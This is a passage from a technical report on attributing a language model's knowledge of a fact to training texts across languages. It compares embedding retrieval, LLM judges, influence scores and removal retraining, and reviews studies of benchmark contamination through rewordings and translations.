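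The Twi study shows how much retrieval results depend on the choice of embedding model. Annan and colleagues tested models on 1,221 Twi questions, using a small collection of 5,357 English passages. A question scores 1/log₂(r + 1) if the right passage has rank r in the top ten, and zero otherwise. They also tested whether the models could find the exact English translation of a Twi Bible passage among 6,195 candidates.

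| System | Question in Twi | Same question in English | Bible translation ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MargEmbed-Akan, trained for Twi by the researchers | 71.5 | 84.7 | 94.6% |
| Google's gemini-embedding-001 | 66.6 | 86.9 | 93.7% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 53.4 | 86.2 | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 51.3 | 82.4 | 22.9% |
| BM25 | – | 69.2 | – |

Every embedding model scored between 13 and 33 points lower when the question was asked in Twi. Their English scores were all close together and did not predict these drops. BM25 with a human translation of the question outscored every embedding model given the Twi original except the new one, which scored higher. A searcher should therefore run a keyword search on the translated question alongside dense retrieval, and test any embedding model on known translations in the language concerned.

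Embedding a large corpus takes a lot of compute, though later searches can reuse the vectors. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, needed about two days on eight GPUs to embed 260 gigabytes of text. At that rate, the 46 terabytes that Xu and colleagues indexed for exact search would take about 70,000 GPU-hours. A smaller embedding model would need less compute.

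#### Similarity search as attribution

Some developers present the results of dense retrieval as attribution. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with a built-in search of its training data. The system averages the model's internal states over a passage of its output, maps the result into the space of a separate embedding model, and returns the training passages with the most similar vectors. The index covers about 11 billion passages and takes up 808 gigabytes, compared with about 45 terabytes for the uncompressed vectors.

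In a test that used 1,000 of the index's own passages as queries, the search returned the query passage in its top ten results 96.8 percent of the time. Compression therefore did little damage, but the test didn't measure how often the search would find a translation or a text that influenced the model.

Madsen and colleagues call their method "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". They chose it because computing the inverse Hessian for influence functions was intractable at their scale. That is a fair reason to avoid the exact calculation, but TrackStar has used an approximation to search a whole pretraining corpus for a model of the same size. The Steerling search returns only candidate statements of the fact, which need checking because a similar passage may not state it.

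#### Checking whether the candidates state the fact

For each candidate, a person or model must decide whether the Persian passage entails the English sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". Translation seems to be a small obstacle for people. FactNet's auditors consulted machine translations for 41 percent of the links they judged, and this changed the estimated precision by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

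Language models can check far more candidates, but there is little evidence of how well they do this across languages. The closest figures come from Spiesberger and colleagues, who used a model to decide whether a training text contained the same problem as a benchmark question. The model identified at least 96 percent of equivalent pairs. When the training text posed a more general problem that covered the question, it missed 30.4 percent of the pairs on one benchmark and 16.5 percent on the other. It wrongly accepted up to 5.5 percent of non-duplicate pairs.

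Even that error rate is a problem when few candidates state the fact. If ten out of 1,000 do, such a judge would accept nine or ten of them and up to 54 others. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore had a stronger model check the pairs the first had accepted. The check can also fail when one passage names Curie and only the next gives her birthplace.

#### Influence scores and retraining

The remaining steps test whether the statements affected the model. Computing gradients for a few hundred candidates is feasible on an open model, although someone must first estimate the curvature matrix. The searcher can then rank the candidates by their influence on the English answer.

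A high score is more convincing when compared with the scores of control texts, such as Persian pages that mention Curie but not her birthplace, or Persian pages about Warsaw. If these score as high as the statements of her birthplace, the scores may reflect the names or the language instead of the fact. It also helps to score the same texts against a Persian version of the query. If a statement clearly influences the Persian answer but not the English one, the model may have learned something from it that it can't use in English.

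Influence scores are least reliable between texts with few words in common, which are the texts that matter most here. The simplified formula from Ren and colleagues, for instance, often got the sign wrong. Different kinds of method also give different results, and Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever one supports their claim. A rights holder and a developer in a dispute should agree on the method before they see the scores.

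To learn whether the Persian statements were necessary, the searcher has to remove them and retrain. This step takes by far the most compute, because it needs several runs with different random seeds and a control that removes the same amount of unrelated text. A fair removal test also needs a more thorough search than proving that some text states the fact. The search must find every copy instead of just one, because the model could still learn the answer from a single missed group of pages.

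A wider filter reduces this risk. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, for example, removed every sentence that named a subject. But a filter like that also removes much else about Curie. If the model then stops giving the answer, it may have relied on the removed statements of the fact, or it may have lost other hints it used to guess.

### Test questions as facts with a known source

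Nobody can be sure which texts taught a model a fact that occurs naturally in its training data. Benchmark contamination, where test questions end up in the training data, is a useful comparison because researchers can add the questions themselves.

#### Rewordings in real training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of test questions. They searched all the data from the later stages of training but only a 1 percent sample of the pretraining data. For each question, they took the 100 closest texts from each dataset and had a language model judge whether they were duplicates. Their definition of a duplicate is broader than this report's because it also counts texts that pose a more general version of the same problem.

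They found at least one duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and for 75.9 percent of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. The closest text was a duplicate for only 28.4 percent of the CodeForces problems, so a search that stopped at the first result would have missed most of the contamination.

The Olmo developers had already tried to remove benchmark questions. Spiesberger and colleagues ran standard decontamination methods on the duplicates. The best method, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, looks for shared strings of 50 characters and removed 6.5 percent of the CodeForces duplicates. All the methods together removed 10.9 percent for CodeForces and 0.6 percent for MBPP.

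They also measured whether such duplicates affect a model. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, raised accuracy on that half from 66 to about 86 percent, while exact copies raised it to 88 percent. Training on the non-duplicate corpus texts with the most similar embeddings barely changed accuracy. Similarity search can therefore mislead when used for attribution, because the nearest texts can have almost no effect on the answers.

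The benefit of rewording varied by task. On a set of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates hardly helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy from 36.9 to 28.0 percent.

On MuSR, accuracy rose just as much on the half of the questions for which the model had seen no duplicates. In a more realistic test, with four duplicates of each question per 10,000 training examples, accuracy on the unseen half was still 10 to 11 points higher than with clean training. Removing the duplicates of one question might therefore change little, because duplicates of the others teach the same skill. Facts are different, because a model can't learn where Curie was born from other people's birthplaces.

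#### Translated test questions

Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, provided the first clear demonstration with translations. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5-7B repeatedly on translated test questions with their answers, using one language at a time, and then tested the models in English. These are the accuracies for Llama:

| Language of the training questions | MMLU, exam questions | MathQA, maths problems |
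|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 42.0% |
| German | 65.3% | 88.2% |
| Korean | 68.1% | 81.7% |
| Chinese | 71.1% | 86.6% |
| Spanish | 80.6% | 94.0% |
| English | 98.0% | 97.8% |

The gains on MathQA were larger, probably in part because translation leaves numbers unchanged. Some of the improvement may also come from practice with the question format, since the clean model had no extra training. On a third benchmark, ARC Challenge, some translations helped and others hurt, which Yao and colleagues attribute to poor translation.

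A detector that checks whether a model can reproduce the answer options found the English contamination easily. For MMLU, Llama reproduced 73.3 percent of the text after training in English, but only 2.3 to 4.8 percent after training on translations. The clean model reproduced 10.0 percent, so by this test the models trained on translations appeared less contaminated than the clean model.

A more recent experiment has a better control and uses Arabic, whose script is closely related to that of Persian. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (Abbas, Shammaa and Awad, 2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on English questions, plus Arabic translations of none, some or all of the test items. With all the translations added, English accuracy on MMLU rose from 57.7 to 69.0 percent for Mistral 7B and from 33.2 to 43.1 percent for Llama 3.2 1B. It rose by 6.4 points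 for Gemma and 2.8 points for Qwen. A standard method for detecting contamination from token probabilities did no better than chance on MMLU for any model.

Adding the Arabic questions and measuring the effect is nearly a removal test in reverse. It shows that texts in one script can raise accuracy in another, at least when researchers deliberately add them late in training. However, the contaminated models had more training data overall, and the results were inconsistent on XQuAD, where the test supplies a passage containing the answer. The experiment also doesn't measure how often a single Persian page in a pretraining corpus would have such an effect.

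Abbas and colleagues propose a check for people who can't see the training data. They ask each question in English, Arabic and French and count how often the model gives the same answer in all three. For Qwen, this share rose from 9 percent without contamination to a peak of 80 percent. Mistral's consistency changed only modestly, even though it had the largest gain in accuracy. High consistency can have causes other than contamination, so the check can suggest that a translated source exists but can't identify it.

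Developers who translate their own corpora can look for test questions before translation, while the words still match. Idahl and colleagues compared models with and without such a filter on their English pages and found that contamination didn't explain their gains. But their filter matches strings of words, so it would miss most reworded questions.

### What a failed search shows

A search that finds nothing is evidence that no statement exists only to the extent that it would have found one. Suppose we think beforehand that a statement exists with probability p, and that the search finds existing statements with probability r. After a failed search, the probability that a statement exists is

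p (1 − r) / (1 − p r)

When Annan and colleagues searched in the other direction, from English to Twi, their own model ranked the right translation first for 93.6 percent of Bible passages, and OpenAI's model did so for 22.6 percent. If these were the values of r and the starting probability were 50 percent, a failed search would lower the probability to 6 percent with their model but only to 44 percent with OpenAI's.

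An English word search has an r near zero for Persian statements, so a failed search barely changes the probability. Coverage also matters. Even a flawless search of a random 1 percent sample of a corpus would have only a 1 percent chance of finding a statement that appears once in the corpus, and a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 100 copies scattered independently through it.

The searcher can estimate r by adding invented statements to the index in several languages and wordings, then counting how many the search finds. This requires no training. The invented statements should vary as much as real ones do, so some should leave out the names or spread the fact over two sentences.

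| Negative result | What it supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| No text matches the English words | No text in the index states the fact in those words | A translation, or an English rewording |
| No text matches the translated names | No text in the index uses those spellings | Another spelling, or a description in place of a name |
| Dense retrieval returns nothing relevant | A statement is less likely, depending on r | A statement that ranks below the cut-off |
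| No candidate entails the fact | None of the retrieved passages seems to state it alone | An error by the judge, or a fact spread over several passages |
| No statement has a high influence score | Each one probably has a small effect | A large joint effect, or a poor estimate |
| Removing the statements doesn't change the answer | The model didn't need that group of texts | Copies that the search missed, other texts that supply the fact, or a guess |

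To distinguish between the explanations that remain after a failed removal test, the searcher can compare the model's answer with its answers to similar queries. If the retrained model also says "Warsaw" for Polish scientists who were born elsewhere, it is probably guessing. If it gets their birthplaces right, and the statements of those facts are also missing from its training data, the search has probably overlooked some texts.
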